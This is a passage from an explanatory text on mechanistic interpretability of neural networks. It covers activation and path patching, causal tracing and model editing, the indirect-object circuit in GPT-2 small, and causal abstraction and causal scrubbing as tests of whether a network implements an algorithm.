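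The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. If the algorithm multiplied S1 by w, the base input would give 4 × 5 = 20 and the source input 9 × 6 = 54, a total effect of 34. Changing only S1 would give an indirect effect of 9 × 5 − 20 = 25, and changing only w would give a direct effect of 4 × 6 − 20 = 4. The remaining 5 appears only when both S1 and w change.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2. Y was the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so Y was 0.14. After "The man said that", Y was 13.1. They measured effects as the proportional change from the base value, so the total effect of replacing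 "nurse" with "man" was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To study attention, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the model's continuations with those for the same sentence ending in "he". In the smallest standard GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, changing the attention of just 10 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. Most of the important heads were in the middle layers. A copy of the network with random weights showed no such pattern. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because effects in a non-linear network need not add up.

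For individual neurons, by contrast, the indirect effects on the profession sentences summed to only 4.0 when each neuron was measured separately. Changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. A search that ranks neurons by their separate effects can therefore miss nearly all of their joint effect.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching measures an indirect effect. Researchers choose two prompts, a base and a source, that differ in one respect and have different correct answers. They copy one activation from the source run into the base run, as in any interchange intervention, and record the change in the output.

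In one version of activation patching, the base prompt is a corrupted one on which the network fails, and the researcher restores an activation from the clean prompt. In the other, the base prompt is clean and the researcher inserts an activation from the corrupted prompt. The two versions can find different components, as the two vault formulas show. Formula A is (a AND b) OR c, where p is (a AND b). Formula B is (a OR c) AND (b OR c), where q is (a OR c). Every input is true in the clean run and false in the corrupted run.

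| Component | Restored in the all-false run | Corrupted in the all-true run |
|---|---|---|
| p, in formula A | Output becomes true | Output stays true |
| q, in formula B | Output stays false | Output becomes false |

Restoring and corrupting can each find components that the other misses. Roughly, restoring a component tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back, and corrupting it tests whether the answer depends on it. Corrupting one component may therefore have no effect if others do the same job, and restoring one may have no effect if several have to work together.

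A patch on a head changes everything downstream of it. If the output changes, the head may have affected it directly or through a dozen later heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to the direct route from one head to a chosen receiver, such as the query of a later head:

1. Run the network on the base and source prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt with the chosen head at its source value and every other attention head held at its base value.
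3. Record what the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the network on the base prompt once more, insert only the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route through them. The feedforward layers are still recomputed, so the "direct" route includes any feedforward layers in between.

### Where a fact is, and where to change it

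Causal tracing is activation patching in the restoring direction, for facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where a language model keeps a fact. In one example the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of". An intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and layer (in practice, at several neighbouring layers together) and measures

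tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the restored activations) − P(Seattle, with noise).

For many facts, the largest effects in the feedforward layers were at the last token of the subject, well before the final layer. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the weights there store the association. Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix so that the model completes the prompt with a new answer. On average, edits worked best at the tokens and layers with the largest effects in causal tracing.

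In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact's location matters for editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at various layers. Edits generally did not work better at layers where the fact had a larger tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

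One reason for caution is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with noise added to the subject and the true answer as the target. In that task, the tracing effect helped to predict success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

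So causal tracing does not locate the best place for an edit. Tracing measures where information about Seattle passes through the network on the way to the output. An edit adds a signal strong enough to override that information, and it can do so at many points. The result undermines the common practice of citing a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

### The indirect-object circuit

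The most famous circuit in a language model is the one that Wang and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, found in GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The circuit's task is to supply the name that completes a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right name is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject.

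Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

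A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occur twice, and saying the one that remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe does something similar with 26 heads.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", find "went" through that record and pass on the position of the first "John" |
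| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one directly and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read this from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Do the same as the name movers, but lower the name's score |
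| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Move names to the output mainly when the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching from every head to the logits, with the three-name sentences as sources, to identify the name movers and the negative name movers. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that the name movers copy names in general, the researchers passed name vectors directly through each head's weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the average head.

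Attention depends on queries and keys, so the next round of path patching targeted the name movers' queries to find out why these heads attend to "Mary". This uncovered the S-inhibition heads. Without their signal, the name movers paid more attention to "John". The signal carries both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. A further round traced the position information back to the induction and duplicate token heads. Researchers already knew that induction heads help to continue repeated text. If "A B" has occurred and "A" comes up again, they help to predict "B". In this circuit, they point to an earlier word instead.

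Nobody knows for certain why the model has negative name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's predictions, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### Three scores and a surprise

A plausible explanation involving 26 heads could still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues tested theirs in three ways. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is that of the circuit alone, with every other attention head mean-ablated. The feedforward layers are never ablated.

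**Faithfulness** is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. It came to 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires that removing any set K of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the whole model leaves them with similar scores, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If the whole model scores much higher, it contains something that the circuit lacks. There are too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but the circuit fails the test because a search for the worst sets found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

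**Minimality** requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes the score compared with removing K alone. The size of this change is |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|. Every head met this criterion, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's score.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it scored better on the most common measure of quality despite being a worse explanation. Its omissions showed up only in the completeness tests with random sets and whole classes of heads.

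Wang and colleagues had discovered by accident what the circuit was missing. To check for overlooked name movers, they ablated all three known ones at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Eight heads that had contributed little before now wrote the right name to the output, and one of the negative name movers began to help. Wang and colleagues guess, but did not test, that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favours networks with backup components.

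Jonas and Kording's chip experiment showed that a component can be necessary for a task without specialising in it. Backup heads create the opposite problem, because they let the model do without the name movers, which do specialise in the task. Backup heads also make it harder to learn what a part does by removing it. If performance drops by only 5% without the name movers, that figure includes the work of the heads that took over, so it is weak evidence of how much the name movers contributed before they were removed.

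The feedforward layers pose a similar difficulty. Ablating any one layer after the first left performance good, but ablating all of those layers at once destroyed it. The circuit doesn't explain what the feedforward layers do.

### How fragile the scores are

Later work has made circuit scores look less solid. Part of the trouble is arithmetic. F is an average over sentences, so a circuit could be far too confident on half of them and far too hesitant on the rest, and still match the model. Many later papers measure instead what share of the gap between a corrupted run and a clean run a patch recovers:

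recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted)),

where M is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio misbehaves when the clean and corrupted runs score nearly the same. If they score 0.2 and 0.1, and the patched run scores 0.4, the patch has "recovered" 300% of the behaviour. Averaging such numbers over a dataset doesn't improve them. Some newer measures keep the score between 0 and 1.

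Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as the replacement values, the cutoff for keeping a connection, and sometimes the search's random seed. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to repeat a search with different seeds, settings and paraphrases of the prompts, and to compare a circuit with random sets of components of the same size. They estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

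Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a circuit that controlled a behaviour on the test prompts proved unreliable on prompts of a different kind. In their view, the experiment supports only the claim that ablating this circuit changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. Calling it *the* circuit for a task claims more than the experiment supports.

### Automating the search

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a team of researchers and considerable judgement. ACDC, a method from 2023, automates the path patching. It starts at the output, patches each incoming connection in turn, drops the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, and works backwards through the connections that remain. It needs a separate run for every connection, and the order of testing can affect the result.

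Edge attribution patching (2024) replaces most of these runs with an estimate. For a connection e that carries one activation on the clean prompt and another on the corrupted prompt, the estimated effect of patching is

(gradient of M with respect to e) · (clean activation − corrupted activation).

The gradient is the rate at which M changes as the activation changes. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimates for every connection in the network. However, a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a ReLU's input is −1, so it outputs 0, and the patch would raise the input to 3. The gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the patch would actually raise the output by 3. A refinement, EAP-IG, reduces such errors by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations.

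Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections or components the network can do without. They tend to find smaller circuits, but their results depend more on the search settings. MIB, a 2025 benchmark, compares all these kinds of methods on the same tasks. Most of these methods look for one circuit for a whole task, but in 2026 Wu and Barez extended EAP-IG to single prompts, because two ordinary questions to a chatbot may have very little computation in common.

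Researchers have also begun to use language models to do this work. The fame of the indirect-object circuit makes these agents harder to evaluate, because an agent that recites the literature, even inaccurately, may appear to have discovered something. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit by citing the "canonical heads" of the published work. The answer credits the paper to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the score of "John", when their main role is to redirect the name movers' attention.

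### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and feedforward layers are large units, so finding out that one matters may not clarify anything. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published Circuit Tracer, a method that uses smaller units. Barez and colleagues describe how it works.

It first replaces the model's feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network in which only a few features, like those in the previous section, are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to it at that layer and every later one. People or language models then label the features based on the text that activates them.

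For a given prompt, the method draws a graph with the active features as its nodes. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = sum over layers ℓ of z(s) × [r(t) · J(ℓ) v(s, ℓ)].

Here z(s) is the activation of s, and v(s, ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation. The matrix J(ℓ) carries that vector through the residual stream and the attention heads to the place where t reads, and r(t) is the direction in which t reads. The strength is therefore the amount s adds to t's total input. To make these contributions additive, the method freezes the attention weights at their values on the prompt and leaves out influence that passes through other features.

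The result is a map of one response with labelled steps, and it doesn't require a corrupted prompt for comparison. But a transcoder only approximates the feedforward layers, so its errors carry over to the graph, which may omit part of the real computation. The raw graphs are often too large to read until researchers prune them or merge nodes. A connection in the graph is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the original model.

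Freezing attention has a less obvious drawback. In the indirect-object circuit, the decisive step is the S-inhibition heads changing where the name movers attend. A graph that treats attention as fixed could show how "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the output is "Mary" rather than "John".

### Why a circuit is not yet an algorithm

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them. In Formula A's circuit, a and b feed into p, and p and c feed into the output. If we change the formula's OR to an AND, the circuit stays the same, but the vault will no longer open in a fire unless both guards also turn their keys. To describe the algorithm a network implements, we therefore also need variables with definite values, a rule for computing each of them, and a statement of which activations correspond to which variable.

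Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm with three steps: listing the names, crossing out repeated ones and giving the name that remains. Their scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality don't test whether the heads carry out these steps. The scores depend only on which heads are in the circuit, so they would be the same even if every description of what those heads do were wrong.

In another experiment, they added a middle sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that "Mary" also appeared twice. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra "John" in the same place did no harm. This supports the explanation, which implies that the model relies on detecting repetition. But the model's behavior doesn't fully match the three-step algorithm, which would cross out both names and leave none to output, whereas the model still preferred "Mary"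 in 77% of cases.

Their experiment on the position signal comes closer to testing an algorithm. Let P be the position, first or second, where the repeated name originally appeared, and let the output be the name at the other position. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", P is "second" and the output is "Mary". If the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead, P is "first". Copying P from that sentence into the original one should change the output to "John".

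Wang and colleagues made the corresponding swap in GPT-2, copying the outputs of the S-inhibition heads between sentences that differed in this way. The average logit difference went from 3.55 in favour of "Mary" to 0.99 in favour of "John". We can predict this reversal from the algorithm with P, but not from the circuit diagram, which has no P. But the reversal was weak, and the difference in favour of "John" grew to 3.16 when the swap also changed which name the signal marked as repeated. An algorithm with P as its only intermediate variable therefore leaves out something the network uses.

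## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

An algorithm and a network that implements it usually have different variables. The adding algorithm has S1 and w, while the network has L1, L2 and L3. To compare them, we need a translation between the two sets of variables. The translation must still hold when we change a value partway through a run, because two formulas can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to such a change.

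Causality researchers worked out the conditions under which one model counts as implementing another, for models of any kind. Rubenstein and colleagues published a basic condition in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern published a stricter one in 2019. Geiger and colleagues applied the stricter condition to neural networks in 2021, and their later paper *Causal Abstraction* extended the theory to variables that have no neurons of their own.

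### Two routes to one result

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Both are causal models. Run(L) is the complete state of L after a run, meaning the value of every one of its variables. If i is an intervention on L, then L_i is the network with that intervention in force. The translation consists of two maps:

- **τ (tau), the state map,** turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm.
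- **ω (omega), the intervention map,** turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

H is an exact transformation of L, in Rubenstein and colleagues' term, if every intervention i in a chosen set satisfies

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Suppose we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into values for the algorithm's variables. We could instead translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. For the network to count as implementing the algorithm, both procedures must give the same value for every variable of the algorithm, including the intermediate ones.

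In the adding network with the neat weights, τ takes S1 from L3, w from L1 and the output from the output neuron, and it does not use L2. The map ω turns "set L3 to 9" into "set S1 to 9". On the input [1, 3, 5], setting L3 to 9 in the network and then applying τ gives S1 = 9, w = 5 and an output of 14. Setting S1 to 9 in the algorithm gives the same values.

The full definition also requires every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it to be the translation of something in the network. Otherwise, the algorithm could contain variables that nobody can test. If one intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation. The interventions must also behave like settings of separate variables, so the order doesn't matter when we set two different variables, and the later setting replaces the earlier one when we set the same variable twice. Geiger and colleagues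 call a set of interventions with these properties an intervention algebra.

Exact transformations can be chained. If assembly code is an exact transformation of a computer's hardware, and a program is an exact transformation of the assembly code, then the program is also an exact transformation of the hardware. So one system can implement several algorithms at different levels of detail. Bubble sort, for example, goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. We can describe every comparison, or only the list after each pass, or only that an unsorted list goes in and a sorted one comes out. All three descriptions are correct abstractions, but the last is just the input-output function, so a correct abstraction isn't necessarily informative.

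### Grouping neurons into variables

Constructive abstraction, a stricter notion from Beckers and Halpern, identifies where in the network to find each variable of the algorithm, which an exact transformation need not do. We divide the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything we ignore. For each variable X of the algorithm, a map π_X turns the values of its group into a value of X. The groups and their maps make up the alignment map, a term unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

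The alignment map determines both τ and ω. To translate a state, we apply each π to its own group. To translate an intervention, we do the same with the values it sets. This works only if the intervention sets whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the resulting τ and ω satisfy the equation.

Any such translation drops the variables we want to ignore, merges each group of remaining variables into one, and merges values whose differences don't matter. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the last operation with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A good abstraction therefore merges the shades into the single value "red."

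Some networks have no such grouping. In the second adding network from the first section, L3 is 2x + 2y + z, L1 is x + y + 2z, and the output is a third of their sum. Suppose we assign L3 to S1 and L1 to w. Copying L3 from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] sets it to 24, while L1 stays at 14. The network then outputs 38/3, about 12.7, but the algorithm would output 14. Assigning L1 to S1 and L3 to w fails too, and assigning both neurons to S1 leaves none for w.

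We can still find the algorithm by describing the same network with new variables:

- u = (2 × L3 − L1) / 3, which always equals x + y
- v = (2 × L1 − L3) / 3, which always equals z

The output is then u + v. To set u to 9 while v stays at 5, we set L3 to 23 and L1 to 19, and the network outputs 14. In this theory, a translation is a change of variables that loses no information. H is an abstraction-under-translation of the network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. This translation step is usually necessary for trained networks.

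### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a puzzle that psychologists use to study abstract thinking. You see two pairs of objects and answer "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "different" if they match within only one. For example, the answer for two circles followed by two squares is "same". Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons and other primates haven't shown that they can.

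The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, and three rules:

- B1 = 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, otherwise 0
- B2 = 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, otherwise 0
- C = 1 ("same") if B1 and B2 are equal, otherwise 0 ("different")

The network has four input neurons, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output neuron. Every neuron after the inputs uses ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. These are its weights, with one row for each sending neuron and one column for each receiving neuron:

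```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0     W2 =  1 -1  1  0     W3 =   1
     -1  1  0  0           1 -1  1  0            1
      0  0  1 -1          -1  1  0  1          -0.99
      0  0 -1  1          -1  1  0  1          -0.99
```

Let each input be 0 or 1. The first two neurons of the first hidden layer compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Both are zero if x1 and x2 are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. Their sum, d1, is therefore the distance between x1 and x2. The other two neurons do the same for x3 and x4, with sum d2. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The first two of these add up to |d1 − d2|, so the output is

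y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × d1 − 0.99 × d2).

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". If the items match in both pairs, y is 0. If they match in neither pair, the total inside the ReLU is −1.98, so y is also 0. If they match in exactly one pair, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

When all inputs are 0 or 1, |d1 − d2| alone would give the right answer. The weights of −0.99 matter in the larger version that Geiger and colleagues describe, where the objects are three shapes, each represented by two arbitrary numbers. If the objects differ within both pairs, the two distances can be unequal, such as 0.5 and 1.2. The difference of 0.7 would look like a mismatch, but subtracting 0.99 × 1.7 makes the total negative. If the objects differ within only one pair, 1% of that pair's distance remains, so the total stays positive.

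In the alignment map, A1 to A4 correspond to the four inputs and C to the output neuron. B1 corresponds to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer, and its value is 1 if their activations are equal. B2 corresponds to the other two neurons in the same way. The map ignores the second hidden layer. Here is an interchange intervention on B1, with (1, 0, 1, 0) as the base input and (0, 0, 1, 0) as the source:

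| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Algorithm (B1, B2, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, same |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, different |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), with the first two hidden neurons from (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, different |

"Different" is the wrong answer for (1, 0, 1, 0), but it is the answer the algorithm gives when B1 has the wrong value.

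For this network we can check every case. Each pair of hidden neurons can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so swapping activations between inputs can produce only nine combinations. In all nine, the output depends only on whether d1 and d2 are 0 or 1, and we have already checked those four cases. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network. The version with three shapes has 81 inputs, which give 81³ (531,441) ways to choose a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues verified that version with a program.

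The proof covers only activations that some input can produce. Suppose we set the first two hidden neurons to 5 each and give the network a second pair whose members match. The two activations are equal, so a map that only checks equality would set B1 to 1, and the algorithm would output "same". But d1 is now 10, so the network's output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "different". Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving π undefined for values that no input produces, whereas Beckers and Halpern required it to be defined everywhere. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore usually covers only the states that the network can reach in normal use or that result from swapping parts of those states.

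### Interchange interventions as a test

Interchange interventions spare us from writing down by hand how thousands of activations translate into the values of a variable, which nobody can do. We assume that, on any source input, the chosen activations stand for whatever value the variable has when the algorithm runs on that input. Then we run the network on a different input, but replace those activations with the ones from the source input. We make the same swap for the variable in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

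Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these comparisons in which the outputs match:

IIA = interventions after which the outputs match / interventions performed.

If the base and source are always the same input, interventions change nothing, so IIA is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

An IIA score means little without a baseline, as the equality network shows. If we assign B1 to the correct two neurons, all 256 combinations of a base and a source match, so IIA is 100%. If we assign B1 to the first hidden neuron alone, 176 of them match, or 69%. But a neuron that the network doesn't use would score 50%, because replacing its value changes nothing, and the algorithm also predicts no change in the half of the combinations where the base and the source have the same value of B1.

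IIA is also an average. In *Causal Abstraction*, it is one case of a general method for measuring approximate abstraction, in which researchers choose a measure of distance between results, a distribution of interventions, and a way to summarise the distances. An earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest distance instead of the average. The choice matters for safety because an IIA of 99.9% over a million interventions leaves a thousand failures, which could all involve the same rare kind of input.

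Even an IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee a constructive abstraction, because IIA compares only outputs. Suppose we add a variable D = x × y to the algorithm for adding three numbers, but don't use it to compute the output. We assign D to L2, which equals y + z and has no effect on the network's output. Swapping L2 in the network or D in the algorithm never changes the output, so the score is perfect. But L2 is 8 on both [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 6], while D is 3 on the first and 4 on the second. No function can map 8 to both 3 and 4, so the full condition fails. In a comparison of several such tests, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner and his co-authors call steps like D "hallucinated circuits".

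Changing one variable at a time, as early versions of the method did, can fail to rule out a wrong algorithm. For example, suppose a network computes its answer three times, in three neurons, and outputs the majority. A wrong algorithm might compute the answer directly from the input and treat the three neurons as having no effect. Replacing one neuron's value never changes the majority, so this algorithm passes every test. Replacing two values at once can change the majority, which shows that the algorithm is wrong.

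### Two models of language inference

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program generated the sentences from a fixed pattern of quantifiers, adjectives, nouns, adverbs, verbs and negations.

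The same program labelled each pair of sentences using a tree-shaped algorithm. The algorithm first compares the matching words of the two sentences, such as the two object nouns. It then combines these results into relations between longer and longer phrases, until it has the relation between the whole sentences. Because the correct labels came from this algorithm, the researchers could ask whether a network that had learned the task worked the same way.

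BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, were almost equally accurate on the training examples, at 99.99% and 99.42%. On new examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 88.50% and the BiLSTM's to 46.32%. The training set contained just enough information for a simple symbolic program to solve the test perfectly, so the BiLSTM's low accuracy on new examples suggests that it had mostly memorised the training examples.

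Geiger and colleagues tested one phrase at a time. To test the object phrase, for example, they used a simplified algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the relation between the object phrases in the premise and hypothesis. When the premise is "every baker admits some odd idea" and the hypothesis is "every baker admits some idea", the first object phrase entails the second, and the premise entails the hypothesis. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a source pair whose objects are unrelated, "book" and "chair", changes the algorithm's answer to "neutral". If the network stores the same relation in some activation vector, copying that vector from the source should also change the network's answer to "neutral".

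The experiments covered many layers and token positions for each phrase, using all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. Only partial success was expected, so the goal was to find the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer and at least one swap changed the answer. For almost every phrase, this set was much larger for BERT than for the BiLSTM.

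Probes could decode the relation between the object phrases from nearly every location tested in BERT, but the swaps worked at only a few. They worked best in the fourth layer, at the premise's object adjective.

Each network had answered all of its 1,000 examples correctly, so the difference between the two appeared only when the researchers intervened. This is good evidence that networks with similar behaviour can perform different computations, although the BiLSTM was also much worse at the task as a whole.

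The evidence that BERT follows the full algorithm is weaker. Both networks had also trained on pairs of shorter phrases, labelled with the relations that the algorithm computes as intermediate steps. Without these extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.51%. The examples therefore gave BERT a lot of help in finding the algorithm's variables, though the BiLSTM trained on them too and benefited less. Every test involved a single variable, so none shows that BERT computes the relation between longer phrases from the relations between shorter ones.

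### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable. It makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows and measures how well the network still performs.

The hypothesis has three parts: a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed algorithm, and a statement of which component of the network corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

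1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each component that matters at this point according to the hypothesis, pick another input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that supposedly don't matter, pick one input completely at random and use their activations from that run.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its component, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for everything that feeds into that component, back to the start of the network.
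5. Compute the output from this mixture, repeat the process many times, and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

Suppose the reference input to the equality network is (1, 0, 1, 0). The two values in its first pair differ, and the first two hidden neurons have activations 1 and 0. Scrubbing may replace these with the activations from (0, 1, 1, 1), where the values in the first pair also differ. The activations become 0 and 1, and the output stays at 0, as it should if these neurons carry only the information that the two values differ.

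Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A balanced string must have as many opening as closing brackets, and no bracket may close before one has opened. The string "())(" passes the first check and fails the second. The researchers had studied this model before and made three claims about it:

- **Claim 1:** Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket. The third checks that no bracket closes too early.
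- **Claim 2:** The first two heads get their information from the first position in the string, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of opening brackets.
- **Claim 3:** The third head uses information from every position about whether the nesting depth goes wrong there.

They scored each combination on a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct labels are shuffled at random.

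| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More specific claims allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. With all three claims, a single run could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

A score of 72% is worse than it sounds. It is based on loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is lower for better models. The intact model's loss was 0.0003. The fully scrubbed model's was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 that a model would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share in the data. The researchers still think the explanation has value, because the model is so confident that even a few errors raise its loss a lot. But the result shows that something important is missing from the three claims.

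The method also exposed gaps in the usual account of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. In a two-layer model without feedforward layers, that account recovered 35% of performance. Several additions, such as letting the heads compare three tokens in a row instead of one, raised this to 86%.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research later wrote that such results led the team to give up interpretability research within a few months. He thought the test makes explanations look bad because they are bad, and that this is partly why few others adopted it. Another researcher replied that explanations of some very small networks, such as those trained on modular arithmetic, had held up well.

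### Which explanations each test accepts

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the result unchanged. Interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the output, and they check whether it changes as the algorithm predicts. Each test therefore accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

Suppose every step of a proposed algorithm just passes on everything it receives. This hypothesis treats all information as relevant, so scrubbing can't swap anything and the network's performance doesn't change. Jenner and his co-authors point out that only scrubbing accepts this empty explanation. An interchange test rejects it because the test compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and this algorithm never computes an answer.

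Scrubbing also compares averages over the whole dataset, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It can give too high a score to an explanation that omits components that make the right answer less likely, like the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. An interchange test on the same data can't either, because every source input has both properties or neither.

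| Proposed explanation | Constructive abstraction | IIA | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an extra step that never affects the output | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every step passes on all it receives | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Makes errors that cancel on average | Rejects | Gives a lower score | Accepts |
| Simulates a chaotic system with less precise numbers | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

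Scrubbing is stricter than the other tests in one respect. If a component influences the output along two routes, scrubbing can compute the component separately for each route, from different inputs. This creates combinations of activations that ordinary interchange interventions never produce, and an explanation may fail on them. But the number of routes and the time the test takes can both grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

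The table's last row gives a reason not to want the strictest possible test. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, which moves chaotically, and the proposed algorithm does the same calculation with less precise numbers. Every step is almost right, but small errors grow until the final positions are completely different. All three tests reject the algorithm, although most people would call it an excellent explanation of what the network does. Jenner and his co-authors describe another method that checks each step separately and finds only a small error here. They expect the tests to agree in most practical cases, and Jenner doubts that a stricter test is always better.

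### No computation without abstraction

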